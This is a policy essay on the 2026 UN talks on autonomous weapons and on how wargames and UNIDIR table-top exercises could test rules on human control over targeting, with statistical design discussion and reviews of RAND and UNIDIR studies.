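Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Of everything in the drafts, the last four terms came closest to describing the information an operator needs to check a machine's proposal. ICRC (2026), a working paper on the July draft, had linked them to the ban on using weapons whose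 effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. In den Bosch says the adopted elements still require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which is a looser form of the same idea.

The December 2025 draft had also told states to refrain from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing the day before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

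Human Rights Watch may overstate one of the losses when it says that the text now covers only humanitarian law and no longer international law as a whole. The chair described the human-control requirement as a means of complying with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to wording the United States had proposed. Norway's delegate thought that this phrase would also cover human rights law, to the extent that it applies in war.

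### From the October vote to the November conference

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved draft resolution L.37. The draft calls on the CCW's members to negotiate additional rules on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to an Institute for Security Studies analysis republished by allAfrica. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no.

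The margin is weaker evidence for the prospects of a treaty than it seems, because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little and many states that vote in New York do not belong to the CCW. In September Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. That is a majority of the parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block negotiations.

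The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*.

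Early on 21 November, the conference agreed a mandate that gives the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument. Anews reports that the group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

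The word "elaborate" has a discouraging history in these talks. In 2021, the previous review conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures during ten days of meetings, Human Rights Watch reported at the time. The new mandate is stronger because it calls for an instrument and puts its legal force on the agenda. But whatever the experts recommend in 2028 will need the agreement of the same governments that wouldn't accept "negotiate" in 2026.

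Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would probably not bind either country.

### The case for binding rules and the case against

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and to limit the use of the rest. ICRC (2026), an introduction to its August paper, says armies should use the remaining weapons only against objects that are military by nature. Other objects, such as a house that soldiers are using, can stop being lawful targets while the weapon is searching.

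Austria wants common rules because each country would otherwise interpret the law differently. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots ahead of the conference, added that governments should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. The gradual automation of air defence gives this argument some support.

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also expects the weapons to reduce some of the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Yet Russia called human control an important element of compliance, as long as each state chooses its forms and methods. The United States had refused to use that phrase in March, but Russia offered to accept no more outside constraint than the United States did, so a government's wording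 is a poor guide to what it would accept.

The United States also argues that people stay accountable throughout a weapon's life, because commanders set the mission, operators watch it and lawyers review the weapon before use. The two powers are right that autonomous weapons are subject to existing law. An army that sends a munition to attack a hospital breaks that law, and a new treaty would hardly make this clearer. Existing law is much less helpful before anything has gone wrong, for instance when a commander wants to know whether two and a half hours is too long. The elements adopted in September do not settle that question either, but the experts can try to do so under their two-year mandate.

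### Speed and adversaries

Ireland proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore argued at the final session that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

Norway replied that the proposal requires only that, when the law calls for a judgement, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. For example, the commander of a ship judges the situation before she switches her gun to automatic, and she doesn't have to approve each burst. If a friendly helicopter is due to land, she has to judge again and must be able to switch the gun off.

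Norway's argument is stronger. The need for speed is a good reason to let a gun fire at missiles by itself, but it can't justify a munition that circles for two hours with no way to recall it, because only the last seconds of that mission are fast.

The argument that adversaries won't keep humans in control applies to more weapons. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising *Financial Times* reporting, says British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Britain promised in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control. Dropping the requirement would be consistent with that promise only if limits set before launch count as control.

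The official's worry is easy to understand in Ukraine, where jamming can stop any drone that has to wait for approval. If the enemy's drones work under jamming and an army's own do not, its soldiers will be in greater danger. American delegates argue more generally that fixed standards would weaken their forces against enemies who don't accept them.

The Red Cross answered part of this argument by telling the group that the measures on the UN list already reflect how armed forces use weapons, including the autonomous ones they have. None of the measures requires a person to approve every target. An army could let a jammed drone search a small area with no civilians in it for a few minutes and still comply. The argument from adversaries is therefore strong against a rule that keeps a person in the loop for every attack, but much weaker against limits on targets, area and time. An enemy's violations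 also don't release an army from its own duties to civilians, and a weapon that picks the wrong target may attack friendly forces.

Enforcement is the harder problem for supporters of a treaty. Investigators can rarely prove what a drone's software did on a particular flight, so a government that cheated might never be caught. Governments would therefore have to think the limits were worth keeping even if the enemy ignored them. That depends partly on how much the limits would weaken their own forces in combat.

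Delegates in Geneva had no figures for that cost, but they could try applying the law to specific cases. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page for the meeting, lists four workshops that UNIDIR scheduled before the morning sessions. In each, UNIDIR gave delegates fictional missions with autonomous weapons and asked them what humanitarian law would require.

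## How a wargame can test a rule on human control

The delegates in UNIDIR's workshops could discuss what the law requires without being under fire. A commander who follows those requirements in a war has too little time, an opponent who exploits them, and troops who may die if she waits. A wargame imitates some of these pressures, so it can show how people act under a rule as well as what they think of it.

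A wargame needs decisions, consequences, and something that makes the decisions difficult, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*. This is often an opponent, but it can also be scarce supplies or conflicting reports. Military exercises, by contrast, mainly check whether soldiers follow their plans and procedures.

### The parts of a game

Suppose an army wants to test the rule that a person must approve each attack on a target near civilians. The wargame's designers write a *scenario* in which the enemy hides rocket launchers in a fictional town and fires them from there at the army's troops. The players command drones that search the town and label some vehicles as launchers.

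Each team has four *roles*: a commander, a drone operator, an intelligence officer and a legal adviser. Their *information* is the drones' video, the software's labels, a map from the day before, and radio reports from a patrol, which sometimes contradict the labels. The *permitted actions* are to approve an attack, refuse it, call it off, or ask the patrol to check.

*Adjudication* means deciding what each action causes. Experts can decide, the players can agree on the likely outcome, or a computer or fixed rules can determine it. For example, a rules table might give each missile a 90% chance of destroying a launcher and specify that each surviving launcher wounds two soldiers every ten minutes.

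The *record* is a log of each order, with the time and what was on the screen. In the *debrief*, analysts ask the players why they acted as they did. Analysts should question players separately before any group discussion, because the others may otherwise adopt a confident commander's account.

The designers also have to settle points that diplomats can leave open. An operator can't apply "near civilians" without a distance, so suppose the designers define it as within 200 metres of an inhabited building or of any civilian the drone has detected. They must also decide whether one approval covers two launchers parked side by side, which is a small-scale version of the old dispute about the word "attack".

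### Discussion, exploration and experiment

A table-top exercise is a structured discussion of set scenarios, usually without an opponent who reacts. It can show how experts interpret the rule, where they disagree and what information they would want. But their answers may not predict what they would do in combat. An officer can sincerely argue for careful checks in a seminar and then approve a strike in ten seconds when her own troops are under fire.

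An exploratory game adds the opponent and the consequences. Armed forces often play such games only once, which can be enough to reveal a problem. For example, the enemy player might park every launcher beside a school and jam the drones' link, because the rule then stops the drones from attacking. The army would want to know about this tactic before adopting the rule.

One game can't show how often the tactic would work or whether the rule changed the result, since nobody played the same game without the rule. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, complain that people often draw general conclusions from such games. They argue that a single game represents at best one possible future, and not necessarily the most likely one.

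In an experimental game, researchers run two or more versions that differ in only one way, repeat each version many times, and assign players to the versions at random. Without random assignment, the more cautious officers might end up in the same version, and their caution would look like an effect of the rule. Goldblum and Reddie, researchers at Berkeley, used this method to study whether players with low-yield nuclear weapons are more likely to use nuclear weapons.

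Armed forces already use similar games when they buy equipment. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes procurement games with tightly controlled scenarios that players repeat several times to compare a few options. Ideally, the players try the new equipment with the old tactics, the old equipment with new tactics, and both together. A rule on human control needs the same kind of testing, because it will probably hinder crews more when they first use it than after they have adapted to it.

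The army could therefore start with a few exploratory games to find the enemy's best responses and then write those responses into an experiment.

### Two versions of the launcher game

In the *limits version*, the drones attack any vehicle that the software labels a launcher within a preset area and period, unless the players call off the attack. Teams may ask to approve attacks first. In the *approval version*, the drones must wait for a person's approval whenever the target is near civilians.

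Everything else is the same in both versions. During the 90 minutes of play, the software proposes twelve vehicles in a fixed order. Six of them are near civilians, and two of those six are ordinary trucks. A patrol report identifies one of the trucks, but only someone who studies the video will recognise the other. The opponent jams the link for fifteen minutes. While it is down, the drones in the limits version keep attacking, but those in the approval version hold their fire near civilians.

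The jamming follows a script because a live opponent would jam at a different moment in every game. The script makes the teams easier to compare but gives the players less influence over events. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between realism, the players' engagement and the usefulness of the data, and warns that players who can't affect the plot may care less about it. The launcher game can reduce this problem if destroying a launcher stops it from shelling the players' troops.

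| Measure | What analysts record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds from the software's proposal to the order | A fast decision may be skilled or careless |
| Wrongful attacks | Trucks hit, and launchers hit despite clearly excessive civilian harm | Lawyers may disagree about "excessive", so they need to classify each case before play |
| Refusals | Trucks spared and launchers let go, counted separately | A combined total would hide whether the team refused the right ones |
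| Losses | Soldiers wounded by surviving launchers | The number depends on the designers' table |
| Explanations | Whether each player can say why the team attacked a target and what it knew about civilians there | Players may invent reasons afterwards, so analysts must check them against the log |

The explanations matter because the rule exists to make someone answerable for each strike. If a team spared both trucks by luck and its commander could not say why she approved the other four attacks, she would have followed the rule but failed the tracing condition, which requires someone who understood what they were doing.

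The researchers should name one main measure before anyone plays. If they test five independent measures and the rule affects none of them, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). A good main measure would be whether a team hits at least one ordinary truck near civilians while the link is working.

The analysts judge the rule's effectiveness only from the minutes when the link is working. During the jamming, the drones in the approval version can't hit a truck near civilians, whatever the players do. Counting those minutes would make the rule look effective even if every team approved every proposal without looking at it. The jammed minutes are still useful for measuring how many more launchers escape and how many more soldiers get hurt because of the rule.

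### How many teams it takes

The four players on a team talk to one another and produce a single set of orders, so researchers should count each team as one observation. With 24 teams for each of the two versions, the army would need 192 players. That is feasible, since *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports a crisis game with 214 national security experts.

Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, which means that if a difference of a given size exists, four experiments in five will detect it. If about half of all teams hit a truck, the smallest difference that 48 teams can detect with this power is roughly

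2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.40

or 40 percentage points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for the power. A slightly different version of the formula gives 37 points. So if 70 per cent of the teams in the limits version hit a truck, the rule would have to reduce that to about 30 to 33 per cent.

| True difference, centred on 50% | Chance that 48 teams detect it | Teams needed for 80% power |
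|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 81% | 48 |
| 30 points | 55% | 86 |
| 20 points | 28% | 194 |
| 10 points | 10% | 784 |

Suppose 14 of the 24 teams in the limits version hit a truck, compared with 9 of the 24 in the approval version. The difference of 21 percentage points isn't statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of requiring approval runs from a 7-point increase in the share of teams that hit a truck to a 48-point decrease. A government that opposed the rule might announce that an experiment had found no effect, although the data would also be compatible with a rule that spared a great many people.

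The researchers can detect smaller differences with the same 48 teams by measuring several decisions per team. If they measure how often teams attack near civilians, for example, each team makes six relevant decisions, which gives 144 for each version. These aren't independent, because a cautious team will tend to be cautious every time. If decisions within a team have a correlation of 0.3, the 144 are equivalent to about 58 independent ones (144 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.3)), and the detectable difference falls to about 26 points. Continuous measures also help. If decision times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, 48 teams could detect a difference of about 16 seconds.

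AI players could fill the missing places and play hundreds of games in a few hours, but researchers would first need to show that a model misses the same trucks as people do, because the launcher game tests whether a person under pressure will notice a truck. In *Human vs. Machine*, language models agreed broadly with the experts but differed from them in individual actions. The results also did not differ significantly between simulated players described as pacifists and those described as aggressive sociopaths. These models dated from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may imitate people better.

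### What the players don't risk

Players in a wargame don't risk death or prison. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks it is a leap to assume that they would behave like real decision-makers under extreme stress, however well the designers represent the consequences. In the launcher game, it isn't clear which way this distorts the results. Players may approve attacks too easily because they can't be put on trial, or refuse too easily because their friends aren't under fire. Games also encourage people to act, because they came to play, but an officer whose superiors are watching may avoid decisions that could embarrass her.

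The test needs only the difference between the two versions of the game, so if the players in both are equally unafraid, their lack of fear should largely cancel out. This holds as long as fear doesn't change how well the rule itself works, but it might. If frightened operators approve everything, a rule that saves many trucks in the game could save none in a war.

The boredom of a Patriot crew's shift is just as hard to reproduce. The launcher game shows players a vehicle every seven or eight minutes because few people would volunteer for a realistic night shift. The players will probably be more alert than real supervisors, so the game may overestimate how many errors a person catches.

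The designers also write the weapon's error rate into the rules, so playing the game can't measure it. Two of the six proposals near civilians are wrong, so if the players catch half of the wrong ones, approval saves one truck per game. If the designers had made only one proposal in thirty wrong, approval would save one truck in ten games but still take up the team's time. Someone could therefore make the rule look good or bad with the same players by changing the error rate.

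The researchers could run the game with two error rates, but to detect a difference in the rule's effect between them, they would need about four times as many teams as to detect an effect of the same size. They would need fewer teams if they measured how often people catch errors and calculated the consequences for other error rates. This assumes that people are just as vigilant when errors are rare. The history of Patriot gives reason to doubt that.

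Human adjudicators can influence the results too. Tecott warns that they often work under time pressure and sometimes push a game in the direction they want. Goldblum and Reddie add that a sponsor might use that influence to justify a programme it favours. Fixed tables reduce the risk during play, but the sponsor can still influence whoever writes the tables. The designers should therefore publish the tables so that critics can rerun the game with different numbers.

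Random assignment makes the two groups of players comparable, but both groups may still be atypical because they consist of experts who were available and agreed to come. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) argues that games with elite players resemble real decision-making more closely than ordinary surveys do. That is reasonable for a game about presidents and nuclear weapons. For the launcher game, the relevant expert may be a 22-year-old corporal who operates drones, in which case colonels and professors would be the wrong sample.

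The results also depend on the scenario. A rule that works in a small town with a patrol nearby may fail in a city where nobody can check the labels. The players' instructions can matter too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report that AI players in a border crisis avoided nuclear war until one side received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran too few games to be sure that the goal was the cause. Still, players told to "destroy the launchers" will probably make different decisions from players told to "protect the town".

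### Whether a wargame should produce statistics

Some professional wargamers would object to the whole experiment. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College, which has used wargames since 1887, write that anyone who wants quantitative rigour from a wargame has misunderstood the method. They think a wargame's value lies in what players say to each other when a plan fails, and they compare a demand for statistics to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They also warn that computer adjudication encourages automation bias, whereas players can argue with a human adjudicator.

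NATO Allied Command Transformation largely agrees. Its handbook says that wargames cannot be reproduced exactly, are better suited to qualitative analysis, and are "not validation tools by themselves".

The other camp replies that officials draw causal conclusions from wargames whether or not the games can support them, so it is better to design games that can. They add that if no two games are alike, researchers should play many and look at the average. Goldblum and Reddie also published the manual and design decisions of their nuclear game so that other researchers could repeat or change it. Reddie and colleagues note that in surveys, one alternative to wargames, people tend to describe their ideals rather than their likely behaviour. That would be a serious flaw in a study of whether officers check targets properly.

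For a rule on human control, the experimental camp has the better argument. The claim that approval prevents wrongful attacks is about cause and effect, and conversation among players can't establish it without a comparison. Researchers could learn from the conversation why the rule failed, for instance because the operator assumed that the intelligence officer had already checked the truck. They can record it in both versions of the game and still compare them.

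Lin-Greenberg and colleagues are more cautious, and recommend using games to explain why something happened rather than to predict what will happen. Tecott finds this too modest. She argues that if researchers learn what causes a behaviour, they should also be able to say something about how probable it is. The launcher game would be of little use to an official if she could learn nothing from it about what the rule would probably do in a real town.

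Experimental wargames have delivered less than their advocates promise. League and Dawson support repeated analytic games but say that most of those they have reviewed lacked adequate control groups and statistics, partly because human players are expensive. The Pentagon's archive might have helped, but *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, describes it as full of half-documented games. A sponsor who can't afford 48 teams would do better to run five good exploratory games than to divide five teams between two versions and report percentages.

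### Questions that belong to other methods

Tecott also advises researchers not to use a wargame when they can easily get real data. Armed forces have records of how long officers spent on real targets and how often they refused to approve them, but seldom release these records. Some of the remaining questions need a different kind of test.

| Question about the rule | Best method |
|---|---|
| How often does the software mistake a truck for a launcher? | Live trials with real sensors |
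| Does an order to abort arrive in time when somebody is jamming the link? | Live trials with a real jammer |
| Does a supervisor still notice errors after a quiet night? | A live trial or laboratory study that lasts the whole night |
| What happens over thousands of missions with different error rates? | Computer simulation |
| What do people do with the rule when an opponent exploits it? | Wargame |
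| Do trained crews follow the procedure? | Military exercise |
| Is the weapon lawful, and under which restrictions? | Legal review |

A simulation can run the same mission thousands of times because no person has to make the decisions, so its programmers have to assume how often an operator would catch an error. If they assume 95 per cent and the players in the launcher game catch half, the simulation will make the rule look almost twice as effective as it is. The game can provide a better estimate of how often operators catch errors, and live trials can provide the software's error rate.

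Counting players' choices can't replace legal review. If all 24 teams in the approval version attacked a launcher beside a full school, their agreement wouldn't make the attack lawful. But lawyers need to know whether a precaution is feasible, and the game gives them some evidence. If most teams missed the truck when they had 20 seconds and recognised it when they had two minutes, a reviewer could require two minutes for each approval, and the army would have to explain why if it couldn't allow that long.

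## What 198 experts chose in the UNIDIR exercises

Between September 2020 and June 2021, Persi Paoli and colleagues ran six table-top exercises for different regions of the world, in which 198 experts filled in UNIDIR's grid for a set of fictional attacks. For each of the five steps in the targeting cycle, the experts chose between full direct control and a human in, on or off the loop. Governments nominated some of the experts and UNIDIR invited the others. The CCW's expert group had to produce recommendations in 2020 and 2021, and UNIDIR wanted to give it something more concrete to discuss than general principles.

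UNIDIR says the experts came from 75 countries, but its published list names only 71. The list includes the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China, Israel or Türkiye. The results are a poor guide to what governments think, because there were fewer than three experts per country on average and some of them were independent.

### Three professions, three questions

All four scenarios took place on land, in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether anyone was inside it, whether the attacker knew its location, and whether the risks to civilians and to civilian infrastructure were low or high. Some of the places at risk, such as housing, were on no-strike lists.

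The experts first filled in the grid in general terms, so that people without a military background could get used to the steps. They then filled it in again for each scenario. That makes 25 choices per person, or nearly 5,000 if everyone finished.

UNIDIR asked the experts for the "most suitable" level of control, which meant something different to each profession. Engineers judged what the technology could do, now and in the near future. Military experts judged what would give an advantage in combat, and lawyers judged what the law would allow. Both of these groups made realistic assumptions about the technology.

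This makes the professions hard to compare. If lawyers wanted more human control than soldiers did, they may have been more cautious or may have answered a more restrictive question. A soldier can think an unsupervised search would be useful and still doubt that it is lawful. UNIDIR could have separated these explanations by asking every expert all three questions.

### The answers at each step

| Step | Lower risk to civilians | Higher risk to civilians |
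|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | Engineers and soldiers leaned towards on or off the loop | Lawyers preferred in the loop |
| Target | All three professions accepted looser control | Lawyers leaned towards full direct control; engineers and soldiers also accepted in the loop |
| Engage | Choices spread almost evenly over all four options if the attacker knew the target's location | The strictest control of any step |
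| Assess | Lawyers and engineers clustered around direct control and in the loop; soldiers spread over in, on and off the loop | No separate result |

The experts accepted the most autonomy in finding, fixing and tracking targets, perhaps because mistakes there are easier to correct. A drone that loses a truck, for example, can look for it again. The lawyers' reservations fit the earlier point that automated searches leave the operator knowing less about a target's surroundings when she has to judge the attack.

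The experts chose stricter control for "engage" than for "target". The lawyers' comments may explain why. They said that the legal assessment starts well before a mission, but that someone has to check that the attack is still lawful when the weapon strikes.

In the easiest scenarios, where the target's location was known and civilians faced little or no risk, the experts no longer agreed on how much human control to require. A rocket launcher alone in a desert, for example, leaves little to check if planners have had its coordinates since the day before. The experts' choices for "engage" in such scenarios spread almost evenly over the four options, with no consensus for looser control. About a quarter wanted an operator to carry out the attack directly, and about a quarter wanted nobody involved.

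Experts' answers varied most on the "Assess" step, possibly because UNIDIR's definition covers both measuring the damage and deciding what to do next, including whether to attack again. An expert thinking of measuring damage might leave the step to software, while one thinking of whether to fire a second missile would want a person to do it. Splitting the step in two might have removed much of the disagreement.

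### No single answer for a whole attack

None of the scenarios led the experts to permit or prohibit every degree of autonomy across all five steps, and they reached no consensus. Persi Paoli and colleagues also report that few chose either full direct control or off the loop "across the steps". Both options appear repeatedly in the results for single steps, so this presumably means that few experts wanted either the operator or the machine to carry out all five steps alone.

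An expert's choice at one step could depend on their choices at the others, so the results for single steps can mislead. For example, one expert might want a person to choose the target but let the drone fire by itself, while another might let software choose the target but want a person to release the missile. Half of this two-person panel would have chosen off the loop for "target", and half for "engage". A reader who saw only those shares might conclude that half the panel would accept a drone that does both alone, when neither expert would.

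To find out which weapons the experts would have accepted, one would need their complete profiles. UNIDIR published only general trends for each step.

### How far the scores can be trusted

UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions and did not intend them for statistical analysis. Its report gives no percentages or counts for the results, so a phrase like "legal experts preferred" might describe a wide gap or a narrow one. Suppose a third of the experts, 66 people, were lawyers and another third were soldiers. Even if both groups had been random samples, their shares for an option could differ by up to 17 percentage points through chance alone (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 66) ≈ 0.17). They weren't random samples, so the real uncertainty is larger and nobody can calculate it.

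The scenarios also changed several conditions at once. Five conditions with two values each allow 32 combinations, and UNIDIR used four, too few to separate the effects of the five conditions however many people take part. For example, the experts disagreed about "engage" when the location was known and the risk to civilians was low, but it is unclear which of the two mattered more. UNIDIR asked the experts to rate how much such factors influenced them, which helps only if people know why they chose as they did.

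Some experts complained that the scenarios left out the enemy's capabilities and their own side's forces. This is a serious gap, because the lawyers accepted in-the-loop and on-the-loop control on the assumption that the operator could always communicate with the weapon. The military experts were split on weapons that keep working without a communication link. Some saw this ability as a major advantage, while others objected that the commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing. UNIDIR could have asked the experts for a second set of scores that assumed the link was down.

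The exercises also had no opponent to react to the experts' choices. *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs* (Herby, 2018) describes an earlier UNIDIR exercise in which diplomats and military advisers played different fictitious states. As the exercise went on, they attached different meanings to the use of armed drones. The experts in the 2020 and 2021 exercises answered as themselves, so they did not see how an enemy would interpret or exploit a weapon they had approved.

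UNIDIR excluded decision-support software and autonomous surveillance systems to save time. But if software such as Maven has prepared the information an operator uses to approve a target, the operator "in the loop" has less control than the experts may have had in mind. According to a submission published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, militaries increasingly use decision-support software in targeting, but the UN talks also leave it out and deal only with lethal autonomous weapons.

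The grid recorded which role the experts gave a person, but not how much time or information that person would have. An expert who chose "in the loop" may have imagined a careful check, not a 20-second one.

The technical judgements are at least five years old. Engineers described the AI of the time as highly brittle, meaning it could fail on inputs only slightly different from what its designers expected, and they expected it to remain so for the foreseeable future. When UNIDIR asked about the next five to ten years, or about 2025 to 2031, it told the experts to assume incremental progress. Part of that forecast can now be checked. The engineers saw it as an aspiration to build a single AI that transfers what it has learned between tasks, which sounds dated now that language models handle many kinds of work. Their warning about brittleness has held up better. Rajan and Badman (2025), neuroscientists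 at Harvard, still list poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons.

### Does the main conclusion follow?

Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that systems that perform every targeting step without any human control or supervision are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The exercises support only the weaker conclusion that most of the experts, given four land missions, preferred to keep a person involved in at least part of the attack.

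The experts' preferences don't establish what they considered unlawful. A lawyer who considers human approval most suitable for a launcher near a village may still think supervision alone would be lawful there. The scores also show that few experts, but still some, chose the unsupervised option throughout. To learn where the experts saw a legal limit, UNIDIR would have had to ask for the *least* human control they considered lawful.

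Existing weapons are evidence against the claim about feasibility. The ICRC writes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, often under human supervision and generally where civilians are absent or excluded. The Harpy munition hunts radars without supervision, and it falls outside the claim only because nothing on board performs the "assess" step. The claim therefore implies that a similar munition that also checked its own results would be infeasible, even though Harpy has worked for decades.

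The military experts called such systems undesirable because they saw no incentive to deploy a weapon that its users can't understand or constrain. That is a good reason to reject unpredictable weapons, but an unsupervised weapon can be fairly predictable over an empty stretch of sea. The exercises also assumed a responsible military, though the engineers warned that reckless actors might put brittle AI into critical roles as soon as they could. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia suggests that at least one army will accept much less control than these experts wanted, even though people had chosen the petrol station.

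The legal claim is the most doubtful of the three, because governments had not settled whether the law always requires direct control or oversight when a weapon selects and engages a target. Robert in den Bosch was still asking delegates that question in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will. The text his group adopted in 2026 did not end the argument.

The conclusion is easier to defend if "any form of human control" includes decisions made before the mission, such as the choice of area, time and target type. A weapon without those limits would attack anything its software identified as a target, anywhere, for as long as it ran. Few commanders would want one, and it is hard to see how its use could be lawful. But the exercises can't support this reading either, because UNIDIR left out the planning stages.

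### What UNIDIR did next

In 2021 UNIDIR was developing a second series of exercises on those planning stages. There seems to be no public record that it took place. UNIDIR's list of events from May 2021 to October 2022 doesn't include it, but the list also omits the first series, which ran until June 2021, so this is weak evidence.

Later consultations filled part of the gap. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (Afina, 2025) reports on meetings that UNIDIR held in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and February 2025. Government experts and some scholars worked through scenarios and discussed how the law applies before, during and after an attack. They broadly agreed that the context of a weapon's use matters and that they wanted concrete measures for complying with the law. They disagreed about whether autonomous weapons are unlawful by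 nature, which again weakens the legal part of the 2021 conclusion.

UNIDIR also found that many disputes about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about the law itself. The lawyers' scores from 2020 and 2021 may partly reflect those disagreements. Two lawyers who differ on how much civilian harm is excessive will probably want different levels of control over a drone, but they might also disagree about the same attack by a piloted aircraft. Also asking the lawyers about the piloted aircraft would have shown how much of their disagreement concerned autonomy.

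The newest version of the method is a set of ready-made exercises. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides 29 scenarios for a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, with ten on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air. Another volume covers a war between Alpha and an armed group. Users add their own weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement, and reach their own legal conclusions.

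Each scenario comes with variables, such as the presence of civilians or the quality of communications, in favourable, adverse and uncertain versions. The compendium recommends starting from a baseline, adding complications gradually and then reassessing the conclusions. If a facilitator changes only one condition at a time, a group can see whether more civilians or a failed communications link altered its answer. Groups could not make that comparison with the four scenarios used in 2020 and 2021. One of the compendium's questions is whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. The earlier exercises did not settle whether people should judge these weapons against human performance at all.

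The new format also drops "assess", the step on which the experts of 2020 and 2021 differed most, because its guidance on levels of control covers only identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

UNIDIR used scenarios from the compendium in the workshops it scheduled for delegates in Geneva in August and September 2026. UNODA's programme gave each workshop ninety minutes and let delegates attend as many as they liked, which suits discussion better than comparison between groups. The compendium's variables can include a failed communications link, but the facilitator decides when it fails, so participants don't face an enemy who starts jamming because he has noticed that their drones hold fire without a link.

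## What happened when players commanded autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organisation, ran two games in which the enemy could jam radio signals. An American company (a unit of roughly 100 to 300 soldiers) fought a Russian one, and some of the American vehicles had no crew.

### Robots as bait

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame and its vehicles' combat statistics so that players could use vehicles that an operator drives by radio and others that fight by themselves. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are too expensive to lose* (2021), the first game had the remotely controlled vehicles and the second, set in the 2030s, had the autonomous ones.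 In the journal version, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) explain that they based the rules partly on the US Army's plans, but let the autonomous vehicles detect, identify and engage targets without human intervention, which the Army did not envisage.

The rules gave the vehicles both strengths and weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming. As in the launcher game, the designers had to set how well the software recognised targets, so the games couldn't show whether anyone could build such vehicles.

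Compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. This fits the experience in Ukraine, where jamming gives engineers a reason to automate more steps. But the evidence is limited, because RAND played each game only once and the two games differed in more than how the vehicles were controlled.

Players used the robots as armed scouts and often, openly, as bait. Using robots as bait could help commanders distinguish fighters from civilians. A soldier may fire at someone she can't identify because waiting could get her killed, but a commander who risks only a robot can let the enemy shoot first, and anyone who shoots at the robot is probably a fighter. An autonomous vehicle offers this advantage only if it is programmed to wait too. Commanders may also be less willing to wait if the robot is expensive,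 and Military & Aerospace Electronics asks whether robot tanks could become too valuable to lose.

The Russian side could stay in place because reconnaissance and artillery were limited. That is an easy case for an autonomous weapon, since a commander's information about a stationary enemy goes out of date slowly. A radar crew that drives into town, as in the earlier example, would have been a harder test.

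Tarraf and colleagues conclude only that such games can bring soldiers and engineers together to work out realistic requirements for new weapons. The players' discussions produced observations about which limitations should be fixed before commanders would accept a system, and which capabilities commanders had to understand fully to use it well. The need for understanding is close to Kwik's condition of awareness, although the players reached it while trying to win a battle.

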